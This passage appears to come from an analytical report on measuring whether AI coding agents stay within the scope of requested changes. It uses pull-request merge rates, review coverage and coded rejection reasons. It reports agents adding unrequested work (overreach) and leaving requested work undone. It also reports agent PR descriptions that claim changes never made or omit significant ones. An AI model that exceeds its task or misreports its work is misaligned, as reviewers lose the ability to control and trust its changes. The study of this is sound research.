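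Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has published the most complete record. Across the seven repositories it covers, including `dotnet/runtime`, maintainers had merged 1,885 of Copilot's 2,963 pull requests. Among decided pull requests, the acceptance rate was 68.6 percent, ranging from 64.8 percent in a new cloud-computing project to 79.7 percent in a set of libraries for AI applications. The record also gives rates for human contributors to `dotnet/runtime`, which were 87.1 percent for Microsoft employees and 79.7 percent for outside contributors. All the data is public, so anyone can check the counts.

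GitHub has also reported on narrow agents that tidy its own code. Hyrax's *GitHub's agents refactor its code. Humans merged 79%* (2026) cites a January 2026 GitHub post about an agent that finds functions in the wrong file. GitHub's staff merged 112 of the agent's 142 pull requests. No public sample isolates such a specific task, and Copilot's overall acceptance rate is a weak substitute for one.

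OpenAI's guide to how its staff use Codex gives anecdotes but no acceptance rate. One engineer merged four pull requests during a day of meetings, but the guide omits how many Codex had proposed. Amplifying's outside figure is more informative. It counted 2,142,760 pull requests that Codex's cloud service opened between 31 August and 25 October 2026, of which 1,839,235 (85.8 percent) were merged.

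| Vendor and agent | Published rate | Merged ÷ denominator | Population and date | Nearest independent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, Devin | 67% | No counts | Devin's pull requests, 2025 | 53.8% of opened, AIDev, to August 2025 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | 67.9% | 535 ÷ 788 decided | `dotnet/runtime`, May 2025 to March 2026 | 58.7% of decided, AIDev, 500+ stars |
| Microsoft, Copilot | 68.6% | 1,885 ÷ 2,747 decided | Seven .NET repositories, same period | 58.7% of decided, AIDev, 500+ stars |
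| GitHub, refactoring agent | 79% | 112 ÷ 142 proposed | GitHub's own code, January 2026 | No close match |
| OpenAI, Codex | None in its guide | Anecdotes of merges | OpenAI staff | 85.8% of opened, public GitHub, autumn 2026 |

### Why a vendor's rate and an outside rate can both be right

A vendor's high acceptance rate may be accurate, even though vendors have a commercial reason to publish their best figures. Cognition's paying customers often keep their code private, while AIDev covers only public projects. A bank that has bought Devin to upgrade thousands of similar files has chosen the task and wants the result, whereas a volunteer maintainer may receive a pull request from a stranger's agent for a change that nobody in the project requested.

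Supervision also varies. Someone with maintainer rights requested each of Copilot's pull requests in `dotnet/runtime`. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* notes that AIDev does not record whether an agent acted on its own or at a person's request. Researchers therefore cannot extract a matching group of supervised pull requests from it. This difference may explain some of the nine-point gap between Copilot's rates in `dotnet/runtime` and AIDev, and the later date of Microsoft's data may explain some of it too.

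Acceptance rates also vary with the period measured, even when the method stays the same. Amplifying calculates its rates over eight weeks, ending about ten days before the count to give recent pull requests time to merge. For 22 June to 16 August 2026, Amplifying found that projects had merged 38,374 of Devin's 63,599 public pull requests, or 60.3 percent. For 24 August to 18 October, Amplifying's *Devin* (2026) gives 58,822 of 83,590, or 70.4 percent. Cognition's figure of 67 percent lies between these two rates.

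A ten-point jump that fast probably reflects who was using Devin as well as how well it worked. Amplifying's sample of about 12,600 recent pull requests came from 1,756 people in the earlier edition, an average of 7.2 each, while a sample of the same size in the later edition came from 1,220 people, or 10.3 each. When use is this concentrated, a few busy teams that merge almost everything can change the overall rate. Codex has about twenty-five times the volume, and its rate changed much less, from 87.5 percent in Amplifying's earlier edition to 85.8 percent.

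Finally, a vendor may count something other than pull requests. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) counts sessions, each of which is one job that a user gives Devin. A session that produces pull requests counts as productive if the customer merges any of them. If ten sessions each produce three pull requests and the customer merges one from each, the success rate is 100 percent by session and 33 percent by pull request. Cognition uses this rule to estimate the engineering hours Devin saves. Its 67 percent figure refers to pull requests, so it should not go on the same chart as a session-based rate.

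### What vendors and outsiders can each see

The same study shows that a vendor can know much more about a single job than an outsider can. Cognition has the user's request, every action the agent took and the resulting code. The request is the most valuable of these for a study of scope. Of the 233 sessions on which Cognition tested its estimates, 63 produced no pull request. In some sessions of that kind, the agent does useful work, such as diagnosing a bug, while in others it lacks the access it needs or asks a question that the user never answers. Public records contain none of this information.

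A company that uses an agent can see some merge data for its own projects. GitHub's *Copilot-reviewed pull request merge metrics now in the usage metrics API* (2026) describes fields that show administrators how many Copilot-created pull requests their organisation merged and the median time to merge. Outsiders cannot query these fields for private code.

They also miss work that isn't publicly identifiable as an agent's. Codex's command-line version runs under the developer's own identity, so Amplifying's rate for Codex covers little beyond the cloud service. Amplifying warns that an agent absent from its ranking may still have many users. If developers clean up an agent's local changes before submitting them, this unidentified work could have a higher acceptance rate than the work that can be identified.

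Outsiders have some advantages over vendors. They can apply one rule to every agent and compare each agent with people working in the same projects, whereas a vendor's session logs cover only its own product. They can read the discussion under each pull request and publish the list of pull requests for others to check. They can also follow the code after the merge, which Cognition's estimate does not do. The company acknowledges that its filter misses defects discovered later. GitHub is unusual because it sells an agent and also hosts its competitors' pull requests.

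### Acceptance and volume

Companies often publish a different kind of number, the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at roughly 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). Cognition says in its 2025 review that Devin pushed about a third of the commits on its web app.

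These statements describe volume, and the acceptance rate can't be calculated from them. Suppose an agent at one company opens 900 pull requests and reviewers merge 540 of them, along with all 60 that people open. The agent wrote 90 percent of the 600 merged changes, and its acceptance rate is 60 percent. At a second company, reviewers merge all 540 of the agent's pull requests and 60 from people. The agent's share is again 90 percent, but its acceptance rate is 100 percent.

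Microsoft reports that Copilot opened 22.2 percent of the pull requests from Microsoft staff and the agent combined in `dotnet/runtime`, and that maintainers merged 67.9 percent of the Copilot pull requests they decided on. The team says the 22.2 percent figure overstates Copilot's share of the work, because people kept the larger and more open-ended jobs for themselves.

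## Why neither a merge nor a rejection settles whether the agent stayed in scope

Acceptance rates can measure scope only if reviewers read the diff, notice any extra work and are willing to hold up the change because of it. The merged code must also be the code that the agent submitted. When these conditions hold, a merge suggests that the maintainers wanted the whole change, since they decide what goes into their projects.

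Suppose the agent in the date-parsing example submits its repair together with the unrequested logging rewrite. The maintainer may merge the pull request without opening the diff, or read the diff and miss the rewrite. She may notice it and let it through because sending it back would take too long. Or she may delete the rewrite herself and merge the rest. GitHub records a merge in all four cases, although the agent went out of scope in each.

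### How much overreach a high merge rate can hide

Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Agents open 1,000 pull requests, of which 200 overreach. Reviewers look at 40 percent of the pull requests, chosen at random, so they see 80 of the overreaching ones. They stop half of those, and everything else merges. Then

merge rate = 1 − 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 96 percent

overreach among merged changes = (0.20 − 0.04) ÷ 0.96 = 16.7 percent.

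If *o* is the share of pull requests that overreach, *r* the share that someone reviews and *s* the share of reviewed overreach that reviewers stop, the merge rate is 1 − *ors* and the overreach rate among merged changes is *o*(1 − *rs*) ÷ (1 − *ors*). The merge rate changes little with the agents' behavior. If *rs* is 0.2, doubling overreach from 20 to 40 percent of pull requests lowers the merge rate only from 96 to 92 percent.

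Maintainers also close pull requests for reasons unrelated to scope. If they close a fifth of the remaining 960 as duplicates or because plans changed, the merge rate drops from 96 to 76.8 percent, but 16.7 percent of merged changes still overreach. Of the 232 pull requests now rejected, 72 overreach, and maintainers closed only 40 for that reason. Overreach is more common among rejected changes (31 percent) than merged ones, yet most rejected changes stay in scope.

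### How often nobody reviews the change

Field data can give rough values for *r*. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's 100-star subset, which ends on 1 August 2025. Of these, 61.4 percent had no recorded review by a person or an AI. Only AI reviewers had commented on another 22.7 percent, so about 84 percent had no visible human participation.

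These figures probably overstate how much code nobody read. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, but a maintainer may have read and approved it silently. Their total of 39,122 comments also equals AIDev's count of general discussion comments, which suggests that they left out comments on specific lines and formal review verdicts. Human pull requests often lack visible review too. In repositories with both kinds, people took part in 30.1 percent of agent pull requests and 30.8 percent of human ones.

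The more recent *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the full pull request histories of 2,860 repositories through February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14 percent for human pull requests. In the invented example, if reviewers looked at 88 percent of pull requests instead of 40 percent and still stopped half of the overreach they saw, the share of merged changes that overreach would fall from 16.7 to 12.3 percent.

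Much of this review comes from the person who ran the agent. Averaged across projects, the author was the only human in the discussion for 40.1 percent of merged agent pull requests and 21.5 percent of human ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agent code appears to get independent review more often than human code if the agent counts as the author, but less often if the developer who used it does. That developer has an advantage in judging scope because she knows what she asked for.

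The decline in unreviewed merges may not have lasted. Amplifying found no human reviewer for 54.5 percent of merged agent pull requests in significant repositories between 16 July and 14 August 2026. That sample has only 268 pull requests, and the tracker may treat authors' comments differently. Treude and Baltes cite a comparison by Faros AI, a developer analytics vendor, between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. Merges without any review were 31.3 percent more frequent in the high-adoption periods.

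Review also varies with the kind of change. Among projects that merge some work unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found no human review for 69 percent of agents' test changes, 41 percent of their refactorings and 25 percent of their bug fixes. Broad changes can also merge quickly and without outside review. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) covers merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in two datasets. Among agent pull requests that changed both a program and the files that control its testing or deployment, 43.1 percent in one dataset and 56.2 percent in the other merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes.

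They also found that, among contributors without permission to merge, agent authorship cut the odds of human review by 63.7 percent. That would lower a 70 percent chance of review, for example, to about 46 percent.

Some projects decide to skip review before the pull request exists. *LGTM! Characteristics of Auto-Merged LLM-based Agentic PRs* (Branco, Canelas and colleagues, 2026; "LGTM" means "looks good to me") studied agent pull requests in AIDev that were merged directly, without review. Repositories tended to merge either all of their agent pull requests this way or none, and mature repositories more often chose none. A merge under such a policy reflects the maintainers' view of agents in general, so it can't be used to judge the particular change. The auto-merged changes were smaller and more focused than others, and maintainers were more cautious about changes that deleted existing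 code.

Even a recorded approval may not come from a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that GitHub's review agent can approve pull requests, while Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly all of the company's internal pull requests but do not approve them.

The invented example assumed that reviewers choose pull requests at random, which is unlikely. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* reports that having at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging in AIDev, perhaps because reviewers spend their time on changes that already look promising. Fewer sprawling changes will merge than the example predicts if reviewers ignore them and leave them open, but more will merge if reviewers trust a familiar developer's agent and don't read its diffs.

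### Descriptions that misstate the diff

Reviewers usually start with a pull request's description, which may not match the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored how well the description matched the code in 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev. The score combines three checks: whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentions actually changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. It flagged 406 pull requests (1.7 percent) as clearly mismatched. The true share is probably higher, since the score caught only 55 percent of the mismatches that human annotators found in a validation sample.

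The researchers then sorted 432 fully or partly mismatched pull requests by hand. In 45.4 percent, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. If the user had requested those changes, such a description hides underreach, as when the description of the half fix says that both date functions now work. In 22.0 percent, the description left out significant changes, which can hide overreach. Another 18.8 percent had placeholder or boilerplate text.

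Projects merged 28.3 percent of the 406 clearly mismatched pull requests and 80.0 percent of the others, but Copilot accounts for much of this difference. It produced 234 of the 406, and only eight of those merged. Many of Copilot's may have been abandoned drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". For the other four agents together, projects merged 107 of 172 mismatched pull requests, or 62 percent, compared with about 82 percent of the rest. For these agents, a misleading description made a merge less likely but usually did not prevent it.

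An accurate pull request description doesn't show that the agent stayed in scope either, since it may list work that nobody requested. Judging scope requires comparing the diff with the request, and Gong and colleagues did not have the requests.

### What 717 closed pull requests show

Peralta and colleagues ran the most direct test of merge and rejection labels, reading 717 closed agent pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. Two annotators coded each pull request using its comments, check results, commits and the circumstances of its closure.

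The 353 rejections fell into three groups. In 126 cases (35.7 percent), there was clear evidence of an agent failure, meaning that checks or tests failed or a reviewer reported that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2 percent) had workflow causes, such as a duplicate pull request, replacement by a newer change, or inactivity. The remaining 117 (33.1 percent) had no discernible reason.

The annotators looked for human involvement in the 364 merges. They found none in 288 (79.1 percent), which they labelled as having no feedback loop. In 28 merges the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer added commits before the merge (15.4 percent combined). The evidence was unclear in the other 20.

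| Agent | Rejected: agent failure | Rejected: workflow | Rejected: unexplained | Merged: no feedback loop | Merged: agent revised | Merged: reviewer committed | Merged: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex | 54 | 19 | 40 | 165 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copilot | 19 | 17 | 21 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| Cursor | 15 | 1 | 6 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Devin | 37 | 69 | 47 | 74 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
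| Total | 126 | 110 | 117 | 288 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

Depending on why the unexplained pull requests were rejected, agent failures could account for 35.7 to 68.8 percent of rejections. The unexplained rejections had no observable comments or failed checks, so the researchers' filter for human comments seems to have let through pull requests that nobody had commented on. In a separate study, Watanabe and colleagues also found no explanation for 59 of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, and could attribute only three rejections to excessive size.

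None of the three groups corresponds to a scope failure. The half fix might count as an agent failure if a test covered the second date function. If the maintainer closed a working logging rewrite because she didn't want it, the rejection would fit neither the definition of an agent failure nor the workflow causes. If she closed it without comment, it would be unexplained. An agent can also stay in scope and still write code that fails its tests. So the share of rejections that involve overreach or underreach could be higher or lower than 35.7 percent.

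Merges are just as hard to interpret. The 79.1 percent without a feedback loop includes both changes that were exactly right and changes with extra work that the maintainer missed or tolerated. The 15.4 percent with human involvement includes some underreach that the merge rate doesn't show. According to Peralta and colleagues, the human interventions commonly dealt with missing tests, the configuration of automated checks or the project's conventions. Where the project required the missing test, the pull request merged after someone finished the work.

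Copilot and Devin account for 54 of the 56 merges with human involvement, while only one of Codex's 167 merges had any. Codex users can reject or correct its work before a pull request exists, so this difference doesn't show that Codex needs less correction.

Watanabe and colleagues report a much higher rate of revision than Peralta and colleagues, who count only changes that involved a reviewer. Watanabe and colleagues count every commit after the initial submission, including those in which developers carried on with their own work. In their sample, 45.1 percent of the merged Claude Code pull requests had such commits, compared with 41.5 percent of the human ones. By either count, many merged pull requests contain code that was not in the agent's original proposal. To judge the agent, an analyst should compare the request with the first version as well as the merged one.

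### Why size and breadth are poor substitutes

Because outcomes are this ambiguous, one alternative is to measure the diff and treat a large or varied change as overreach. Findings from Watanabe and colleagues appear to support this approach. They classified 213 merged Claude Code pull requests and 221 human ones by purpose, and found that 39.9 percent of the agent pull requests served more than one purpose, compared with 12.2 percent of the human ones. The agent pull requests also added more lines, with a median of 48 against 24, although the median number of files was two in both groups.

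However, most of the extra purposes seem to be tests, which are in scope wherever a project requires them. The most common combinations were a new feature with tests (9.0 percent of agent pull requests), refactoring with tests (7.7 percent) and a bug fix with tests (7.7 percent). If few pull requests fit more than one of these combinations, excluding all three leaves about 15 percent of agent pull requests with several purposes, close to the human figure.

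Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* that the share of agent pull requests that include tests rose from 31 to 52 percent over the period they studied. An analyst who treated multiple purposes in a pull request as a sign of overreach would have seen apparent overreach increase, even if agents had only become better at following projects' rules.

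Researchers disagree on whether agents make larger changes than people. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests in AIDev with 5,081 merged human ones and found the agents' changes smaller and more localised. They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, the chance that a randomly chosen human pull request is larger than a randomly chosen agent one, minus the chance of the reverse. It was 0.45 for both the number of files and deleted lines, and 0.28 for added lines. They also report that human pull requests have more commits, but that result looks unreliable because they count 440,295 agent commits in a subset for which AIDev lists only 88,576.

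The conflicting results probably come from different samples, and both could be correct. Unlike Watanabe and colleagues, Ogenrwot and Businge used a group dominated by Codex and did not match authors.

Even a reliable size comparison would not measure scope. The half fix is smaller than the complete fix because the agent left something out, so a study that equates small changes with restraint would count this underreach in the agent's favor. And a one-line edit that switches every user to a new date format could be serious overreach. Ogenrwot and Businge acknowledge that their measures approximate a pull request's scope without capturing its intent. Size is more useful for choosing which pull requests to read by hand, if the analyst reads some small ones too.

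### What the maintainer's verdict covers

One might reply that the maintainer's opinion is the one that counts, because she is responsible for the project and has to maintain the code. If she merged the change, an outside researcher would have little standing to call part of it unwanted.

Merges are worth taking seriously as evidence of usefulness, especially when the person who merged the change also requested it. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) began one analysis with 6,819 accepted agent pull requests and kept the 6,337 (93 percent) in which the same developer had assigned the task and merged the result. These developers knew what they had asked for, including requirements they never wrote down.

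A maintainer who merges a pull request is judging the whole branch. Suppose the requested date repair is worth 10 units to her and the unrequested logging rewrite is worth −6, because she will have to maintain it. Merging both gives her 4 units and closing the pull request gives her nothing, so she merges. Asking the agent to remove the rewrite makes sense only if she values the time for another round of review at less than 6 units. If the repair were worth only 5 units and another round would take too much time, she would close the pull request, even though the rewrite is the same. A maintainer may therefore accept more unwanted code when the requested work is more valuable.

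A merge is even weaker evidence against underreach. Repairing one of two broken functions may be better than repairing neither, so a maintainer who knows the work is incomplete can sensibly merge it and open a new issue for the rest.

A reviewer's decision also reflects only what she knew at the time. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests which found that merging was a poor guide to the quality of the code afterwards.

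The disagreement is partly about what the analyst wants to know. An unrequested logging module that pleases the maintainer should count as a success in a study of user satisfaction, but as overreach in a study of whether agents keep to their instructions.

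## Coding review comments and closure reasons for scope complaints

Review comments can explain why a pull request was merged or closed. For example, a reviewer might write that a logging rewrite doesn't belong in a date fix. To turn thousands of such comments into a rate, the analyst uses *coding* in the social science sense, which means giving each comment labels from a fixed list. The analyst draws a sample, writes the list, has two people label the sample independently and measures how often they agree. A language model can then label the rest, once the analyst has checked its labels against those people assigned.

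### Drawing the sample

Closures and comments need separate samples. Pull requests closed without merging show why maintainers rejected work, but they leave out complaints about work that was later fixed and merged. A sample of comments includes those complaints but covers agents unevenly. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) had review records for 51.2 percent of Copilot's pull requests and 5.4 percent of Codex's, so a random sample of comments from such data overrepresents Copilot. Neither closures nor comments include corrections that developers typed during a live session.

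Researchers often sample the same number of closures from each agent so that the less common agents are well represented. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, 2026) sampled 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents and 109 from people, all from AIDev's 100-star subset. They attributed eight of the 545 agent rejections (1.5 percent) to excessive size. Seven of those eight came from Claude Code, which accounts for only 109 of the roughly 7,260 rejected agent pull requests in their data. Weighting each agent by its actual number of rejections lowers the share to about 0.5 percent.

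Rare labels also need large samples. To measure a complaint that appears in 5 percent of explained closures to within 2 points, an analyst needs about 460 closures with a stated reason. If 69 percent of closures have no stated reason, as in Nakashima and colleagues' agent sample, she has to read almost 1,500 closures. She should save the text immediately, because pull requests can disappear. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani and colleagues could no longer open 38 of the 600 pull requests they had sampled.

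Comments need some cleaning before coding. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* started with 9,403 comments and kept 2,735, after dropping bare acknowledgements, links, short replies such as "same here" and comments by developers outside the study. A scope study should keep the short replies, because "same here" under a complaint about an unrelated edit is a second complaint.

### A codebook with separate scope labels

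The codebook below keeps overreach and underreach apart and sets aside the cases where a remark alone can't settle the matter.

| Label | Use it when the reviewer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated change | objects to work that does not serve the request | Overreach |
| Over-engineered | says the requested work has more code or structure than it needs | Overreach |
| Too large | objects only to the size of the pull request | Possible overreach |
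| Duplicates existing code | points to code in the project that the agent should have used | Possible overreach |
| Incomplete | says that an explicit part of the request is missing | Underreach |
| Also needs | names further work that the request plainly required | Underreach |
| New request | asks for something the original request did not cover | Neither |
| Faulty | says the work is wrong, whatever its extent | Neither |
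| Silent or unclear | gives no usable reason | Unknown |

A coder can give one comment several labels. Most published studies record only one main reason per pull request, so scope complaints go unrecorded when there is a more serious fault. Watanabe and colleagues quote a closing comment on a Claude Code pull request in a PyTorch repository: the change "has some hallucinations, new CSS changes, and more importantly breaks the UI". They cite it as a case of broken functionality, which was clearly the main reason. Under this codebook, the comment is labelled both "faulty" and "unrelated change", because it lists new styling as a defect and the task seems to have been to extract existing code. The coder should check that the request did not mention styling.

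Another reviewer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Ehsani and colleagues give this as an example of an "unwanted feature", but "too large" fits better. The reviewer wants the work split up but doesn't call any of it unwanted, and the agent's user may have asked for all of it, so the remark counts only as possible overreach.

The third example, from *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026), is a complaint that "the detail property is not provided". The complaint is coded "incomplete" if the bug report mentioned the property and "also needs" if a correct fix depends on it. If the reviewer had only just thought of the property, the complaint is a "new request" and the agent did nothing wrong.

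Coders should therefore read the request as it stood when the agent began, before reading the comment. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) examined 7,581 Copilot pull requests from August to November 2025 and found that developers sent the agent back to work in 42 percent of them. In the 20 they read closely, the common reasons included refining the requirements and pointing out that Copilot had misunderstood the task. These two cases are easy to mix up, but a refined requirement is a new request, while a misunderstanding may have left requested work undone.

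Many comments give an instruction without a reason. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 32.6 percent of human reviewers' comments on agent code make a suggestion without asking a question or naming a weakness, compared with 11.7 percent on human code. For example, "Delete this file" may mean that the file is unnecessary or that it is broken. Coders should record whether the reviewer stated the complaint or the coders inferred it. Otherwise, a comparison of agents with people will rely more on guesswork for agent code than for human code.

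### Where existing taxonomies put scope complaints

Researchers designed the published taxonomies to explain rejection or to sort comments by topic, so scope complaints appear in them under other names.

Ehsani and colleagues use eleven labels. "Unwanted feature", with 24 cases, is the closest to overreach, but its examples include a complaint about size and a remark that more recent work had superseded the change. Underreach is easier to find because "incomplete implementation" is a separate label, with 15 cases. Some of the nine "misalignment" cases, in which an agent failed to carry out a reviewer's instructions, may also be underreach. The largest group, 228 pull requests, had no meaningful human involvement and made up 38 percent of the 600 sampled, or 41 percent of the 562 still accessible.

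Nakashima and colleagues added four reasons to Watanabe and colleagues' list. Seven reasons appeared only among agent rejections, including the three closest to overreach: the change was too large, added no value or was more complex than necessary. This is limited evidence that those reasons are specific to agents, because only 41 human rejections had a stated reason, compared with 169 agent rejections. If the eight "too large" cases had been distributed at random among those 210 rejections, all eight would have been agent rejections about 17 percent of the time. Neither list has a label for unfinished work.

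Studies of bug fixes have the opposite gap. Abujadallah and colleagues sorted 306 rejected fixes from four agents, excluding Codex, and found 14 reasons, none of which is overreach. They put two fixes under "insufficient" and 17 under "incorrect fix", which they define as functionally incorrect or incomplete, so between two and 19 cases are underreach. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) has a single label for incorrect and incomplete fixes, which covers 50 of its 326 cases. The half fix would get the same label as a patch that repaired neither date function.

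*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) classifies comments on particular lines rather than closures. Most of its twelve themes are kinds of work, such as testing, documentation and security. Complaints about unnecessary or redundant code fall under "refactor" (14 percent of comments), and requests to restore a file fall under "undo" (10 percent). Both themes also include ordinary requests to tidy or reverse bad code, so the combined 24 percent is not an estimate of overreach. Complaints about omissions are spread across the themes for core features, tests and documentation.

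| Study | Sample | Overreach appears under | Underreach appears under | Closed in silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 rejections, Claude Code, early 2025 | Too large (3), too complex (1), no added value (1) | No label | 64.1% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 rejections, AIDev | Part of "unwanted feature" (24) | "Incomplete implementation" (15), perhaps "misalignment" (9) | 38% abandoned or not reviewed |
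| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 agent and 109 human rejections, AIDev | Too large (8), no added value (6), too complex (1) | No label | 69.0% agent, 62.4% human |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 rejected fixes, AIDev | No label | "Insufficient" (2), part of "incorrect fix" (17) | 49.3% without a clear reason |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 rejected fixes, AIDev | No label | Part of "incorrect or incomplete" (50) | 4.0%, plus 4.6% never reviewed |
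| Haider and Zimmermann | 19,007 line comments, AIDev | Part of "refactor" and "undo" | Part of several themes | Does not apply |

The taxonomy of reverted changes by Oukay and colleagues includes overengineering but groups it with unintended side effects, which can come from a change that stayed in scope.

### What silent closures do to an estimate

Watanabe and colleagues' 92 rejections show how much the missing reasons matter. Maintainers or authors closed three pull requests as too large, one as too complex and one as adding no value. Another 28 closures had other explanations or, in one case, an ambiguous one, and 59 had none. The share related to scope is then

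at least 5 ÷ 92 = 5 percent,

5 ÷ 33 = 15 percent among the closures with some explanation, and

at most (5 + 59) ÷ 92 = 70 percent, if every silent closure was about scope.

The middle figure is right only if the people who didn't explain themselves had the same mix of reasons as those who did. They may not have, since a maintainer might not bother to explain why she closed a sprawling change, and a developer who abandons his own experiment has nobody to explain it to. Even if the assumption holds, 33 cases are so few that the 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 31 percent.

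The 5 percent minimum is open to dispute. The author of one oversized pull request closed it "in favor of smaller, more focused PRs", which suggests that some of the work was still wanted. The change that added no value was technically correct but did not address the performance bottlenecks that mattered, and the problem may have been in the request. But counting the comment about new CSS would add a sixth case. None of the five cases involves underreach, so these bounds don't apply to it.

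The Claude Code part of Nakashima and colleagues' sample gives similar numbers, though the two samples may overlap. Eight of the 109 rejections had one of the same three reasons, and 54 had no stated reason. The three reasons therefore account for 15 percent of the explained rejections, and for between 7 and 57 percent of all rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones had the same reasons.

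The comparison of agents with people is less informative. Across all five agents, 15 of 545 rejections had one of these reasons and 376 had no stated reason, so the true share lies between 3 and 72 percent. For people, none of the 109 rejections had one of these reasons and 68 had no stated reason, so the share lies between 0 and 62 percent. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the data can't show which group had more work rejected over scope.

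The number of closures counted as silent depends partly on how thoroughly researchers look for a reason. Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for 151 of 306 fixes, while Alam and colleagues left only 28 of 326 without an explanation or a review. Both studies used AIDev. A likely cause of the gap is that Alam and colleagues checked linked issues to see whether another pull request had solved the problem. They attributed 72 rejections to this, whereas Abujadallah and colleagues found 18 superseded by another change. Alam and colleagues also included Codex, but it accounts for only four of the 28, so it doesn't explain the gap. Peralta and colleagues could not explain a third of rejections, and *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 38.8 percent without feedback.

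Inferring why a pull request was closed without comment works less well for scope complaints than for other reasons. Researchers can find a duplicate or a failed test without any comment, but they have no evidence of a maintainer's objection to an out-of-scope logging rewrite if the maintainer never states it. Researchers who infer reasons from other evidence will therefore tend to find duplicates and test failures, and to underestimate how common scope complaints are.

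Nakashima and colleagues suggest filtering out closures that are likely to be silent. One rule removes pull requests that their author closed within seven days, and another removes those closed within 45 days by someone who had not commented. The second rule has an average precision of 73 percent across silent and explained closures, so it misclassifies many of them. Such rules can help an analyst find explained closures to read, but the silent ones should stay in the denominator.

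Later data do not suggest that maintainers now give more reasons for closing pull requests. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests, up to July 2026, with "slop" or a similar term in the title or label. In most cases the maintainer gave no further reason. The stated reasons range from build failures to the impression that a change "looks AI to me", from which an analyst can learn nothing about scope. The median pull request added only 33 lines in two files, so size was probably not the usual complaint. The sample can't be used to estimate a rate for agents in general, because it contains only work that maintainers had already condemned, and 42 percent of it comes from two repositories.

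### How far coders agree

Two coders who label at random will sometimes agree, and they will agree often if one label is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p* is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *e* is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Watanabe and colleagues report that their coders agreed on 68.5 percent of the 92 rejected pull requests (kappa 0.49), or 63 of them, and disagreed on the other 29. In the final table, 59 pull requests have no explanation for the rejection. If the coders had agreed on all 59 from the start, they would have agreed on only four of the remaining 33. More probably, they also disagreed about whether some pull requests had an explanation. Either way, the count of five scope-related cases depends heavily on how the researchers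 settled their differences.

Ehsani and colleagues began with a similar kappa, 0.55, on their first 50 pull requests. They discussed the disagreements, revised the labels and coded another 50, after which kappa was 0.91 over all 100. That figure includes the 50 they had already discussed, so it probably overstates how well two new coders would agree. Their scope labels are also broader, with one "unwanted feature" label where Watanabe and colleagues distinguish excessive size, lack of value and conflict with the community's interests. Broad labels are easier to agree on, and Peralta and colleagues reached a kappa of 1.0 with only three categories of rejection.

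Raskin and colleagues had the same coders answer factual questions and interpret reasons. Kappa was between 0.90 and 1.0 on factual questions such as who closed a pull request and whether its author had disclosed using AI. They deliberately did not measure agreement on the reasons, because they regard differences of interpretation as information. That is reasonable when the aim is to discover what maintainers complain about, but an analyst who wants a rate needs to know how much it would change with different coders.

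An overall kappa can be high even when coders agree poorly on a rare label. Suppose two coders read 100 closures and each marks five as overreach, but they have only two in common. They agree on 94 of the 100, yet kappa for overreach is 0.37. The analyst should report kappa separately for overreach and underreach, along with each coder's rate and the final rate. If coders use the narrow labels, she can combine them afterwards and still separate them later. Coders also benefit from practising on cases left out of the results, as Alam and colleagues did with 20 pull requests before reaching a kappa of 0.82.

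### Extending the labels with a language model

Haider and Zimmermann gave Gemma 3, a small open model, the definitions and typical keywords of the twelve themes and had it label their comments. In a test on 571 comments from 100 pull requests, its labels matched a person's 78.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. On average, the model found 73 percent of the comments that belonged to each theme.

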